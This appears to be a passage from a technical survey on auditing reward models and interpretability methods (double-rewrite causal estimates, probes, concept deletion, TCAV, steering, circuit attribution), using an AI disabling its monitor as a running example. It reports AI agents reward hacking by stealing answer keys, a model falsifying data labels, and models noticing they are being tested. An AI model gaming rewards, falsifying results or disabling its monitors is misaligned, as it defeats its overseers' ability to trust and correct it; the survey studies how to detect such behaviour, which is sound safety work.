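ATE = E[R(X, Y(1)) − R(X, Y(0))]

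Here X is a prompt, R is the reward, and Y(1) and Y(0) are versions of the same answer with and without the attribute, identical in every other way. E is the average over many prompts and answers. If the result is positive, the attribute raises the reward on average.

The average depends on which answers the auditor starts from, so Reber and colleagues also define one effect for answers that already have the attribute and another for answers that lack it. Suppose that lengthening a short answer raises its reward by 3, while long answers score 1 less than they would if they were short. If half the answers are long, the average effect of length is (3 − 1)/2 = +1. If 90% are long, it is 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.6, so the sign reverses even though the reward model is the same. For behaviour that a language model rarely shows, such as disabling a monitor, the effect on answers that lack the behaviour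 is probably more useful, because training would start from those answers.

### Rewriting twice

The naive way to estimate an attribute's effect on reward is to subtract the average reward of answers without it from the average reward of answers with it. This mixes the attribute's effect with the effects of whatever else differs between the two groups. If negative film reviews contain more typos than positive ones, a reward model that lowers its reward for typos but is unaffected by sentiment will seem to reward positive sentiment.

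Rewriting the answers removes this problem, but the rewrites can change more than the intended attribute. Reber and colleagues told GPT-4o to change one attribute and nothing else, but it nearly always corrected typos as well. They solve this by rewriting each answer twice, first to change the attribute and then to change it back, and comparing the two rewrites with each other instead of with the original. Both rewrites have corrected spelling, so spelling no longer affects the comparison.

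Suppose a reward model subtracts 2 from an answer's reward if the answer disables a monitor, and adds 3 if GPT-4o has polished it. The original answer leaves the monitor on and has a reward of 0.

| Text | Reward |
|---|---|
| Original, monitor on | 0 |
| First rewrite, monitor off, polished | −2 + 3 = +1 |
| Second rewrite, monitor on again, polished | 0 + 3 = +3 |

Comparing the first rewrite with the original gives +1, so the reward model appears to encourage disabling the monitor. Comparing the first rewrite with the second gives the correct effect, 1 − 3 = −2.

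The error from a single rewrite has the opposite sign when the original already disables the monitor. That original has a reward of −2 and its rewrite +3, so the estimate is −5. In a balanced collection the errors of +3 and −3 would cancel, but they do not if one group is larger or if the rewrites correct more in one group than in the other. When a tenth of the answers disable the monitor, the single-rewrite estimate is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = +0.4, which still has the wrong sign.

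One of the paper's examples shows a similar reversal. ArmoRM gives a reward of 0.113 to a short answer explaining why shaking your limbs after stretching feels good. When GPT-4o lengthens the answer, the reward rises to 0.127, which suggests that ArmoRM rewards length. But when GPT-4o then shortens the longer version, the reward rises to 0.138, which suggests that ArmoRM penalizes length. The second rewrite is short, but it is also clearer than the original.

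### Two assumptions behind the cancellation

Reber and colleagues prove that the double rewrite gives the correct effect on average, with an error that shrinks as the number of answers grows, if two assumptions hold:

- The rewriter's side effects do not depend on the direction of the rewrite. GPT-4o must be as likely to fix a typo when it makes a review positive as when it makes one negative.
- The side effects add to the reward separately from the attribute. Fixing a typo must be worth the same in a positive review as in a negative one.

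They present these as conditions under which the method works, not as facts about language models. Both could easily fail in a safety audit.

The first assumption fails if the rewriter adds a warning whenever it describes disabling a monitor. If the warning adds 2.5 to the reward, the first rewrite above gets +3.5 instead of +1, and the estimate becomes 3.5 − 3 = +0.5. The second rewrite does not cancel the warning's effect, because only one of the two texts contains the warning. Reber and colleagues had a related problem with safety-trained language models, which tended to avoid making answers less helpful, so the researchers had to check that the rewriter had followed its instructions.

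Their sample rewrites include another failure of this kind. To make an answer about criminal justice degrees negative, GPT-4o changed "able to" to "unable to" in a description of what a graduate can do. ArmoRM's reward fell from 0.107 to 0.039, then returned to 0.109 when GPT-4o reversed the change. The rewrite turned a true statement into a false one, so the drop may reflect accuracy more than sentiment. A second rewrite cannot remove this error because the falsehood appears only in the negative version.

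The second assumption fails if the attribute and the side effect interact. For example, a reward model might subtract 2 for disabling a monitor when the prose is clumsy but add 1 when it is fluent. Both rewrites are fluent, so their difference is +1, whereas the effect in the original, clumsy answers is −2. An auditor might still prefer to know the +1 if the language model in training writes fluently.

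The method also needs an attribute that applies to the answer. When GPT-4o was told to change the sentiment of a neutral question about folding clothes and then change it back, it produced a question about folding them so that they are "annoyingly the same size". The wording of the instruction can also distort the measurement. Asking for a more helpful answer that provides additional information makes the answer longer, so the measured effect of helpfulness includes an effect of length.

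### Tests with planted correlations

To check the method, Reber and colleagues used attributes whose true effect they could guess. One was whether a film review starts with a vowel, which should hardly affect its reward. In their test, reviews starting with a vowel also tended to contain scrambled words, such as "yoru" for "your". The naive estimate turned negative. The single-rewrite estimate did too, because GPT-4o unscrambled the words when rewriting. The double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

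The paper lists ten of these reviews with ArmoRM's rewards. The three that start with a vowel average 0.065 and the other seven average 0.085, so the naive effect is −0.020. In one of the three, correcting the scrambled words raised the reward from 0.064 to 0.096, and the single-rewrite method counts this increase as a penalty of 0.032 for starting with a vowel. The second rewrite has a reward of 0.095, which reduces the apparent penalty to 0.001.

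The paper prints similar samples for other attributes, and the same calculation gives the estimates below. All rewards come from ArmoRM and are multiplied by 1,000. The complexity sample has no naive estimate because all ten answers started out simple.

| Attribute | Answers | Naive | One rewrite | Two rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with a vowel | 10 | −19.8 | −4.5 | +1.2 |
| Longer | 8 | +14.1 | +18.8 | +2.0 |
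| Positive sentiment, in dialogue | 10 | +14.2 | +15.8 | +20.1 |
| More complex | 10 | none | −0.8 | +6.2 |
| More helpful | 8 | +63.6 | +33.4 | +4.2 |

For two of the five attributes, the average changes sign when two rewrites are used instead of one. The two methods give opposite signs for 14 of the 46 individual answers. Samples this small cannot establish ArmoRM's true preferences, and the +1.2 and +6.2 could both be due to chance. But they do show that the sign of a small effect can depend on the method. Reber and colleagues also found that one rewrite and two gave substantially different estimates in the full experiments, which used thousands of answers.

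Fewer sign changes would not necessarily mean better estimates, as the helpfulness sample shows. The original answer summarizes a conversation about treatments for anxiety and gets a reward of 0.164. GPT-4o's unhelpful version, "There are pills and talking", gets 0.047. When GPT-4o was told to make this version helpful again, it could not restore the missing information, so it asked the user for more details about pills, and the reward fell to 0.040. Comparing the two rewrites suggests that helpfulness slightly lowers the reward, although the original answer was clearly more helpful and scored far higher. GPT-4o did not see the user's prompt when rewriting, which Reber and colleagues acknowledge could be a problem for complex attributes like helpfulness.

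Another test used a sentiment classifier as the reward model, with its score for positive sentiment as the reward. The classifier is accurate, so a review's length should not affect the score much. Reber and colleagues made 11 versions of a collection of about 9,100 film reviews. In the first, half of the positive and half of the negative reviews were long. In each later version, more of the positive reviews and fewer of the negative ones were long, until all the positive reviews were long and all the negative ones were short.

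The naive estimate of the effect of length grew as the correlation between length and sentiment increased, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero. Suppose a perfect classifier gives every positive review 1 and every negative review 0. If 80% of positive reviews and 20% of negative ones are long, long reviews average 0.8 and short ones 0.2, so the naive estimate of length's effect is 0.6 even though the classifier ignores length.

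Reber and colleagues repeated this with ArmoRM and 5,148 answers from HelpSteer, a collection in which people rated each answer's helpfulness and complexity. As the researchers increased the correlation between the two ratings, the naive estimate of helpfulness's effect rose. Both rewriting methods gave nearly constant estimates, and the double rewrite was steadier. But a steady estimate can still be wrong. If GPT-4o always loses the same information when it makes an answer unhelpful, changing the mix of answers will not reveal the loss.

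### Length and complexity in public reward models

Reber and colleagues then compared three public reward models: FsfairX, OffsetBias and ArmoRM. FsfairX had a reputation for favouring long answers. The games company NCSOFT had built OffsetBias to correct several suspected biases in FsfairX, including this one.

The naive method overstated FsfairX's preference for length, so part of the model's reputation for favoring long answers may have come from test data in which the longer answers were also better. OffsetBias had removed the remaining preference but appeared to penalize complex answers. ArmoRM did not penalize complexity and had little length bias, as in the earlier, much smaller test.

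An unsigned score would not have shown whether the correction to OffsetBias had left too much of the old preference or reversed it. Complex answers tend to be longer, so training a model not to reward length may also have taught it to penalize complexity, though Reber and colleagues did not test this explanation.

Such tests are cheap. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60. The pairs would be harder to write for a reward model for AI agents, because an agent's actions affect later steps. If an agent disables its monitor at step 3, the messages it receives at step 4 should change too, so a transcript that differs only at step 3 may be impossible.

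### Scoring every one-word answer

RATE can test only attributes that an auditor has thought of. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, looked for unexpected preferences by testing every possible single-token answer to a question. They recorded the reward each token in the model's vocabulary received as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens for models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Google's Gemma, including pieces of words, foreign scripts, computer code and emoji.

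They did this for ten of the best public reward models, which had 2 to 27 billion parameters and included three Skywork models and ArmoRM. This produced about 1.8 million scores in total. Testing two-token answers the same way would take billions of scores for each model, so they used a search algorithm to look for high- and low-scoring longer answers.

For the smallest model, the highest-scoring tokens were words for love, wonder, hope, joy and bliss, with rewards of about 4. The lowest, at about −9.5, were slurs and words for rape, murder and Nazism. The rankings differed greatly even between models from the same developer, so developers cannot assume that one highly rated reward model will train the same values as another.

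The plus and minus signs of these rewards mean little by themselves. Developers usually train reward models on pairs of answers, with a formula that depends only on the difference between two rewards:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_a − r_b))

Adding 20 to every reward would make all of them positive without changing any preference, so only comparisons between rewards show which answers the model favors. The smallest model gave "pathologist" −9.25 and "killers" −9.31, so by this formula it would prefer "pathologist" to "killers" as the greatest thing ever only about 52% of the time. Reading the −9.25 as disapproval of pathologists would still leave unexplained why the word scores about as low as "killers".

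Christian and colleagues also found that the models systematically devalued terms for gay people, Black people and Jews. They suggest this is an unintended effect of training models to be harmless. If such terms appear mostly in hateful answers, which human raters reject, the reward model may learn to penalize the terms themselves. A language model trained on that reward could then learn to avoid mentioning these groups even when mentioning them would be respectful or useful.

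A model that gives a low score to a single word naming a group may penalize any mention of that group, or only an abrupt one-word answer that reads like an insult. The models also overvalued common words, so the word's rarity may explain part of the low score. An auditor could test these possibilities with pairs of full answers that differ only in the group they mention. The single-word scores would help the auditor choose which groups to test first, much as hand-made gridworld images exposed a rule that nobody had suspected from the agent's ordinary behaviour.

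Christian and colleagues found that the wording of the question also affected how finely the models distinguished between words. When the question asked for the greatest thing, rewards varied more among pleasant words than among unpleasant ones. A negatively worded question reversed this pattern. The researchers compare the reversal to framing effects in people, whose choices often depend on whether the same options are described as gains or losses.

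An auditor who tests only one wording of a question could therefore miss a difference between two answers. A reward model might give similarly low scores to lying and to disabling a monitor as answers to "What is the best thing an AI system could do?" Asking for the worst thing might separate them more clearly. The auditor would then have to interpret the scores in reverse, since a high reward for "sabotage" would be a good sign.

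Christian and colleagues also compared the models' preferences with those on EloEverything, a website where volunteers choose between pairs of people, things and ideas from Wikipedia. The preferences partly matched, so the models' rankings reflect something about human values and not only quirks of the networks. Reward models were more informative here than the language models trained on them, because the tokens that fine-tuned language models were most likely to produce in reply were mostly common openings such as "The" and "A".

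### From the reward to the trained model

Even a correct average treatment effect is not enough to predict what training will do. A language model learns from the answers it produces, and in those answers a harmful trait may be correlated with another trait that the reward model scores highly.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring which pressures in reinforcement learning make a model's traits more or less common. Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research want to replace arguments about why a trait spreads with numbers that others can check, and then to remove the pressures that favour misaligned traits. They report that they confirmed the framework in experiments on several training pipelines.

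Measuring how often a trait appears, however precisely, does not reveal these pressures. In Apollo Research's tests, summarized in *A Science of Scheming*, GPT-6 Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra remarked in 41% to 51% of samples that it might be in a test, so Apollo did not treat the low rate as substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way. Training could have made the model more honest or better at noticing tests, and the two would call for different responses.

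*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows how a calculation of this kind can work. It uses the Price equation, which biologists developed to describe how natural selection changes the average of a trait. In the equation's simplest form, the change in the average equals the covariance between the trait and reproductive success. For a language model, reward takes the place of reproductive success.

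Consider a simplified training step that multiplies each answer's probability by 1 + η(r − r̄), where r is the answer's reward, r̄ is the average reward and η is a small number. If a share p of the answers has a trait, the step changes that share by

Δp = η × p(1 − p) × (r̄₁ − r̄₀)

where r̄₁ and r̄₀ are the average rewards with and without the trait. The last bracket is the naive difference of means, calculated on the model's own answers. The estimate that misleads an auditor about what a reward model values is thus the right one for predicting the first steps of training.

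The average treatment effect and the difference of means can have opposite signs. Suppose disabling a monitor lowers the reward by 2, but the answers that disable it also solve harder problems, which raises the reward by 3. The average treatment effect is −2, while the difference of means is +1. If 10% of answers disable the monitor and η is 0.1, the next step raises that share by 0.1 × 0.09 × 1 = 0.009, to 10.9%, even though the reward model penalizes disabling the monitor.

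*Trait Hitchhiking* first tested the equation in an artificial setting where the reward depended on an answer's hidden quality and the trait was only correlated with that quality. The researchers varied the strength of the correlation and how common the trait was at the start, then trained with GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt. The sum of the changes predicted by the Price equation closely matched how the trait's frequency actually changed. A trait that no answer displayed could not spread, however strongly it was correlated with reward, which follows from the factor p(1 − p).

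In further experiments on small language models, a trait's initial correlation with reward was associated with whether the trait became more or less common, but the size of the change could differ. One reason to expect this is that the correlation changes during training. In the monitor example, once the model can solve hard problems without disabling the monitor, the difference of means moves towards −2 and the trait should become less common.

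An auditor therefore needs to check the direction of two effects. Rewriting answers can show whether the reward model itself gives higher scores for disabling the monitor, and comparing rewards among the language model's current answers can show whether the next round of training will make disabling it more common. If the reward model penalises disabling the monitor but the current answers that disable it still tend to earn higher rewards, changing how the reward model scores that behaviour would be the wrong repair. Developers could instead add training examples that solve the hard problems with the monitor on.

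## Probes and concept directions

Researchers can train a probe on a reward model's activations to look for an internal representation of a behaviour. Changing the answers shows only how the model responds to text. But a probe that detects monitor-disabling could be equally accurate whether the rest of the model penalizes, rewards or ignores that behaviour.

### Detecting reward hacking

Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes for reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward through a shortcut, such as stealing the answer key, instead of doing the task. Goodfire tested three open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three benchmarks for AI agents and found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs.

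They also compared average activations on simple synthetic code examples to find a direction in activation space that accompanies the cheating. To check what it represents, they looked for internet text that activates it strongly. One passage was about computers designed to be fast only during speed tests, and another was about a network that cheated by hiding information in an image. Their probes caught cases of reward hacking that language models reading the agents' written reasoning had missed.

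A monitor that pauses suspicious runs only needs to detect cheating, but an auditor who wants to know what the model's objective favours also needs to know how the signal detected by the probe affects behaviour. The signal could contribute to cheating, reduce it, or be a by-product that later layers don't use, and the probe could be equally accurate in all three cases. The high rate of cheating is better evidence of what training encouraged than the probe is.

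Accuracy is also hard to interpret without the base rate. If 96% of runs contain reward hacking, a detector that labels every run as hacking is 96% accurate.

### Deleting a concept

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested whether a network uses what a probe can detect. They studied BERT, an early language model that predicts words from their context. Their method trains a linear probe for some property, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, and removes the direction the probe relies on. For a direction w of length 1, the new activation is

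h′ = h − (w·h)w

The probe can no longer predict the label from h′, but a new probe might predict it using another direction. Elazar and colleagues therefore repeat the two steps until a new probe does at most one percentage point better than always guessing the most common label. They then pass the edited activations to the rest of the network and measure how well it still predicts words.

Any deletion can damage a network, so they also deleted the same number of random directions for comparison. The table gives percentages for BERT's final layer. Before any deletion, BERT predicted about 94% of the words correctly, a high figure because the words were visible in the input.

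| Property | Most common label | Probe accuracy | Words correct after deletion | After random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 11.4 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Detailed part of speech | 13.2 | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Basic part of speech | 31.8 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 86.1 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 59.3 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 58.5 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

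The probes detected the start of a phrase more accurately than grammatical relations. Yet deleting information about phrase starts slightly improved word prediction, while deleting grammatical relations eliminated almost all of its accuracy. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the loss in word prediction was about −0.09. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer need them in the final ones.

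The result for grammatical relations is less certain than it looks. The method removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and removing as many random dimensions hurt word prediction nearly as much. Elazar and colleagues also gave the deleted labels back to the network and retrained its output layer. This fully restored word prediction for basic parts of speech but only raised it to 73.8% for grammatical relations, so the deletion had also removed other information.

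The results also depend on the task, so a property that is useless in one setting may be slightly useful in another. When BERT had to predict hidden words, as it did in training, deleting information about where phrases end lowered its accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while a random deletion lowered it to 57.3%.

Elazar and colleagues measured how much accuracy fell and the KL divergence between the old and new predictions. Both measures can show that BERT uses a property, but not which words become more likely when the property is present.

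### Pushing a concept to either side

A later method, AlterRep, replaces the concept instead of deleting it. Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, start from the same set of probe directions, w₁, w₂ and so on, which are at right angles to each other. They first delete the concept and then add it back with a chosen sign:

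h_N = h − Σ(wᵢ·h)wᵢ

h⁺ = h_N + α Σ|wᵢ·h|wᵢ

h⁻ = h_N − α Σ|wᵢ·h|wᵢ

Here α sets the strength of the change. Every probe classifies h⁺ as having the concept and h⁻ as lacking it, whatever the original activation was.

The two example rewards and a third that ignores the monitor show what this adds. Suppose an activation records a helpfulness of h = 2 and a monitor-disabling value of d = −0.5, with α = 4.

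| Activation | R = 1.5h | R = 1.5h − 2d | R = 1.5h + 2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, d = −0.5 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Concept deleted, d = 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Pushed to the positive side, d = 2 | 3 | −1 | 7 |
| Pushed to the negative side, d = −2 | 3 | 7 | −1 |

Deleting d changes the reward by 1 in both models that use it. The sign of the change differs, but an auditor can interpret it only if they know that the original d was negative. With AlterRep, the auditor chooses the sign of d, so comparing the last two rows is enough to tell a penalty from a reward.

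Ravfogel and colleagues used the method to study how BERT chooses between "is" and "are" for the gap in sentences such as "The skater the officers love … happy". The correct verb is "is", because the gap lies outside the relative clause "the officers love". If BERT represented the gap as inside the clause, it should match the verb to "officers" and wrongly choose "are". Shifting the activation towards "inside" should therefore increase errors, and shifting it towards "outside" should reduce them.

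Both predictions held in some of the middle layers, though not equally well. Pushing towards "inside" raised the probability of an error by up to 14 percentage points. Pushing towards "outside" lowered it by at most 2 points, which was within the margin of error. But BERT's error probability started at only 8%, so there was little room for improvement. Among the sentences BERT had originally got wrong, the reduction was as large as 16 points. The intervention had no significant effect where the clause should not matter, for example when both nouns were singular. Pushing along random directions did not produce the predicted pattern.

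The probes were accurate in every layer, but only changes to the middle layers affected the verb as predicted. An auditor who chose a layer by probe accuracy could easily pick one where the intervention has no effect. Ravfogel and colleagues caution against drawing strong conclusions from such a null result, because the later layers are not linear and may process the edited activation in ways the method does not account for. The edits are also large. With α = 4, the value they used, the activation ends up four times as far along each probe direction as it started, and such activations may rarely occur in normal use.

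### Counting the direction of responses

Most of the scores in the earlier sections kept the size of an effect and lost its sign. Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), by Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, does the reverse. To test whether stripes make an image network more likely to answer "zebra", they train a linear classifier to separate the activations for striped images from those for random images. The classifier's weight vector, scaled to length 1, is the concept direction v. For each zebra photograph x, they compute

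S(x) = ∇f(x)·v

where ∇f(x) is the gradient of the "zebra" score with respect to the activations. S is positive if moving slightly towards "striped" raises the score. The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra photographs for which S is positive.

A score of 0.9 means that the concept raises the class score in 90% of the photographs, but it does not show by how much. If S is +0.01 for nine photographs and −5 for the tenth, the TCAV score is 0.9, although the average effect is −0.49. Kim and colleagues note that the score uses only the sign of S and that one could define a version that includes its size.

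A score of 0.5 can mean either that the network ignores the concept or that the concept strongly raises the class score in half of the photographs and strongly lowers it in the rest. The method's significance test does not distinguish these cases. Kim and colleagues train the classifier many times, typically 500, with different random images, and reject the concept unless its scores differ reliably from 0.5. The test removed a false result in which dots seemed important for recognising zebras, but it would also reject a feature like x₁ in the earlier example f = x₁·x₂, whose effect reverses depending on x₂.

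In a controlled test, Kim and colleagues trained four networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions that were correct to varying degrees. They then removed the captions to see which networks relied on them, and TCAV scores closely matched the results. Fifty people who were shown saliency maps instead correctly identified whether the image or the caption mattered more only 52% of the time. The experiment tested which concept mattered more, but it did not test whether TCAV can detect a concept that counts against a class, because a picture of a cab and the word "cab" both support the answer "cab".

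### Classifier weights with the wrong sign

TCAV's sign is only as reliable as its concept direction, and a classifier's weights can misrepresent how a concept appears in the activations. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) illustrates the problem with an example from brain recordings, in which one channel picks up a brain signal s mixed with a heartbeat d, and another picks up only the heartbeat.

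| Signal s | Heartbeat d | Channel 1 (s + d) | Channel 2 (d) | Channel 1 − channel 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 1 | −3 | −2 | −3 | 1 |
| 0 | −3 | −3 | −3 | 0 |

Subtracting the second channel from the first recovers the signal exactly, so the best weights are +1 and −1. The second channel does not contain the signal, but a reader might conclude from its negative weight that the signal lowers activity there. Statisticians call such a channel a suppressor variable because the classifier uses it to suppress noise.

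Suppressors also occur outside brain recordings. *Explainable AI needs formalization* gives the example of a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Since normal blood pressure rises with age, a model may have to correct for age to judge whether a reading is high. Age would then have a negative weight, which a doctor could mistake for a sign that older people are at lower risk.

The sign of a suppressor's weight depends partly on how the noise enters the channels. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) gives the second channel's weight as −b/(ac) when the first channel is a·s + b·n and the second is c·n, where s is the signal and n is the noise. Changing the sign of b or c reverses the sign of this weight, although the second channel still contains no signal. The weight can also be large. In another of Haufe and colleagues' examples,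 the channel without signal gets twice the weight of the channel that contains it.

A channel's weight can even have the opposite sign to its actual relationship with the signal. Suppose channel 2 also picks up half of the signal, so it records 0.5s + d. The signal then equals 2 × channel 1 − 2 × channel 2. Channel 2 has a weight of −2, although its activity rises with the signal.

Haufe and colleagues correct for this by multiplying the weights by the covariances between the channels:

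a = Σₓw / Var(ŝ)

Here w is the list of weights, Σₓ is the table of covariances between channels, and ŝ is the classifier's output. Each channel's result is its covariance with the output, divided by the output's variance. If s has variance 1, d has variance 4 and the two are independent, the correction gives the following.

| Channel | Contents | Weight | Corrected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, original example | s + d | +1 | +1 |
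| 2, original example | d | −1 | 0 |
| 1, changed example | s + d | +2 | +1 |
| 2, changed example | 0.5s + d | −2 | +0.5 |

The corrected values match how strongly the signal appears in each channel, including the sign. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) finds that permutation importance also gives credit to a suppressor. In the original example, shuffling channel 1 adds 10 to the mean squared error and shuffling channel 2 adds 8, so channel 2 looks nearly as important as channel 1 even though it contains no signal.

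Some researchers discard the sign even after correcting it. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* applies the correction to brain recordings and then takes absolute values, on the grounds that class labels, correlations between sources and other arbitrary factors can still affect the sign. Correlated sources are a more serious problem than labels, because swapping the labels reverses every sign at once, and a researcher who knows which class is which can allow for that.

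An auditor should not apply the correction to the reward model's own weights, which already show how the output changes when one feature changes and the others stay fixed. In the earlier example of f = a − 0.5b, where a and b have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, the covariance between b and the output is 0.9 − 0.5 = +0.4, so the corrected value for b would be positive even though the model penalizes b. The correction is for finding what a concept looks like in the activations. The auditor can then use the uncorrected model to measure the concept's effect.

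### Corrected concept directions

*Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) uses the same idea to find concept directions in image networks. It replaces the classifier's weights with the covariance between each activation and the concept label. When the label is either "present" or "absent", this direction is the difference between the two groups' average activations.

They show the effect on TCAV with a model that subtracts one activation from another, f = a₁ − a₂. The concept increases both activations equally, so its true direction is (1, 1) and it has no effect on the output. But training a classifier to detect the concept also reduces its sensitivity to noise, which can tilt its weights. The measured sensitivity is positive if the weights tilt to (1, 0.5) and negative if they tilt to (0.5, 1). Because the model's gradient is the same for every input, the TCAV score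 would be 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, when it should be 0.5. Retraining the classifier would not reveal the error if the noise tilted the weights the same way each time. The difference of averages gives the correct result.

Pahde and colleagues then generated pictures of birds in ten classes, each defined by a single part, such as a certain wing. The networks had to use that part because all the others were random. On the VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0 networks, the corrected directions got a perfect score, unlike the classifier directions. In one example, noise in the classifier direction made the defining wing appear to be evidence against its class in VGG16.

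That example is better evidence about direction than the overall scores are, because Pahde and colleagues measured success as |TCAV − 0.5|. A method would also have scored perfectly if it gave the defining part a TCAV score of 0, meaning that the part always lowers the class score.

Better directions can also help repair a model. Pahde and colleagues added timestamps to some photographs of melanoma so that networks would learn to use them as a shortcut. They then retrained the networks to ignore the timestamp direction. On VGG16, the share of relevance that an attribution method assigned to the timestamp fell from 0.62 to 0.26 with the corrected direction, but only to 0.54–0.60 with classifier directions. On two other networks, the corrected direction made little difference to this measure.

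Classifier weights are still better for detecting whether a concept is present, because they are trained to do this. The correction also does not remove anything that regularly accompanies the concept, such as the writing quality that may have distorted the concept directions in reward models.

### Steering in the wrong direction

The effect of steering along a concept direction often varies from one input to the next, which makes steering a less direct test of sign than it seems. Tan, Chanin and colleagues measured this variation in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024), using 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, most of them about a model's personality or attitudes. In each question, one answer matches a behaviour, such as accepting correction, and the other does not.

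They calculated the steering direction as the average difference between the activations for answers that match the behaviour and answers that don't. They added this direction to the model's activations, multiplied by seven strengths from −1.5 to +1.5, and recorded the logit of the matching answer minus that of the other answer. The slope of this difference against the strength should be positive. A negative slope means that steering towards the behaviour makes the model less likely to choose the matching answer.

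Every behaviour tested had negative slopes on some questions, and several had them on nearly half. The average effect can hide this, as with other signed averages.

Part of the variation came from how the questions presented the answers. Some directions worked better when the matching answer was labelled A, others when it was B, and steering tended to work better towards "Yes" than towards "No". Tan and colleagues had balanced these labels in the data they used to find the directions, so balancing does not prevent the problem.

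The two models tested, Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat, had trouble with similar behaviours. Steering also carried over to new prompts better when the unsteered model behaved similarly in both settings. This is a drawback for auditors, who often want to study behaviour that a model rarely shows.

In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tested Llama-2-7B-Chat on 36 of these question sets, using 250 questions to find each direction and 500 to test it. Overall, steering moved the answer the wrong way on about a third of the questions. The rate ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour, so for the worst behaviours the sign was no more reliable than chance. Seven ways of writing the training prompts gave similar results, even though some of the directions they produced were almost at right angles to each other.

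Two measurements that an auditor can make before steering anything helped predict which behaviours would be reliable. Steering reversed less often when the differences for individual questions pointed in similar directions, and when the activations for matching and non-matching answers overlapped less along the steering direction. Suppose the matching answer raises some activation by 3 on two thirds of the questions and lowers it by 3 on the rest. The average difference is +1, so steering raises the activation on every question, which is wrong for a third of them. Braun's (2026) thesis on the same model and question sets, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, concludes that steering is unreliable when a single direction is a poor approximation of how the model represents the behaviour.

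*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three other kinds of steering on up to 36 models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Many of the models did not improve, and some got worse. The results measure how well steering works overall, so they do not give a rate of reversals.

Results on newer models also suggest that the direction of the effect is uncertain. *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (Becker, Chu and Lao, 2026) proposes adjusting the strength of steering to each prompt. On one set of questions, this method moved the output in the intended direction 72.6% of the time, compared with 42% for ordinary steering. The other 58% may include cases in which the output did not move, so it is not a reversal rate. The method tries several strengths and measures the effect of each before choosing one. That is reasonable for controlling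 a model, but it requires knowing which effect is wanted, and an auditor is trying to find out what the effect is.

In all of these tests, the researchers knew which answer should become more likely, so they could recognise a reversal as a failure of steering. An auditor who adds a "disabling the monitor" direction to a reward model does not know whether the reward should rise or fall. If it falls on a third of the prompts, the direction may represent the behaviour badly there, or the reward model may really penalize disabling the monitor on those prompts and reward it on others. The auditor could first check whether adding the direction makes a separate probe more confident, on each of those prompts, that the answer disables the monitor. If it does and the reward still falls, a real penalty becomes the more likely explanation. The auditor could test this without the direction by writing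 two versions of each answer, one that disables the monitor and one that leaves it on, and comparing their rewards.

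## Circuits and neurons in language models

Circuit research starts from a behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name, and looks for the parts of the model that produce it, whereas probing starts from a concept the researcher has chosen in advance. The parts are usually MLP blocks and attention heads, which are the parallel units inside an attention block. Researchers call the connections between parts edges, and a circuit is a subset of parts and edges that carries out the behaviour. Even GPT-2 Small has on the order of 10,000 edges, so researchers rank them automatically, and a widely used ranking discards the sign of each edge's score.

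### Edge attribution patching

Measuring the effect of every edge by activation patching takes one run of the model per edge. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2024), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, estimate all the effects at once with edge attribution patching (EAP). They run the model on a clean prompt and on a corrupted one, and compute gradients for the clean run. The score of an edge is

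Δ = (e_corrupted − e_clean) · ∂L/∂e

Here e is the activation that the edge carries, and L is a measure of the output, such as the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a wrong one. The score estimates how much L would change if the edge carried the corrupted activation. Suppose the clean activation is (2, 1), the corrupted one is (0, 1) and the gradient is (3, −1). The score is −2 × 3 + 0 × (−1) = −6. Corrupting the edge should therefore lower L by 6, which means the edge supports the right answer.

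Syed and colleagues then take the absolute value of each score, sort the edges by it and keep the top k as the circuit. An edge with a score of +6, which works against the right answer, therefore ranks the same as an edge with a score of −6, which supports it. The method is still in use, and *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for circuit research, includes it among its stable methods.

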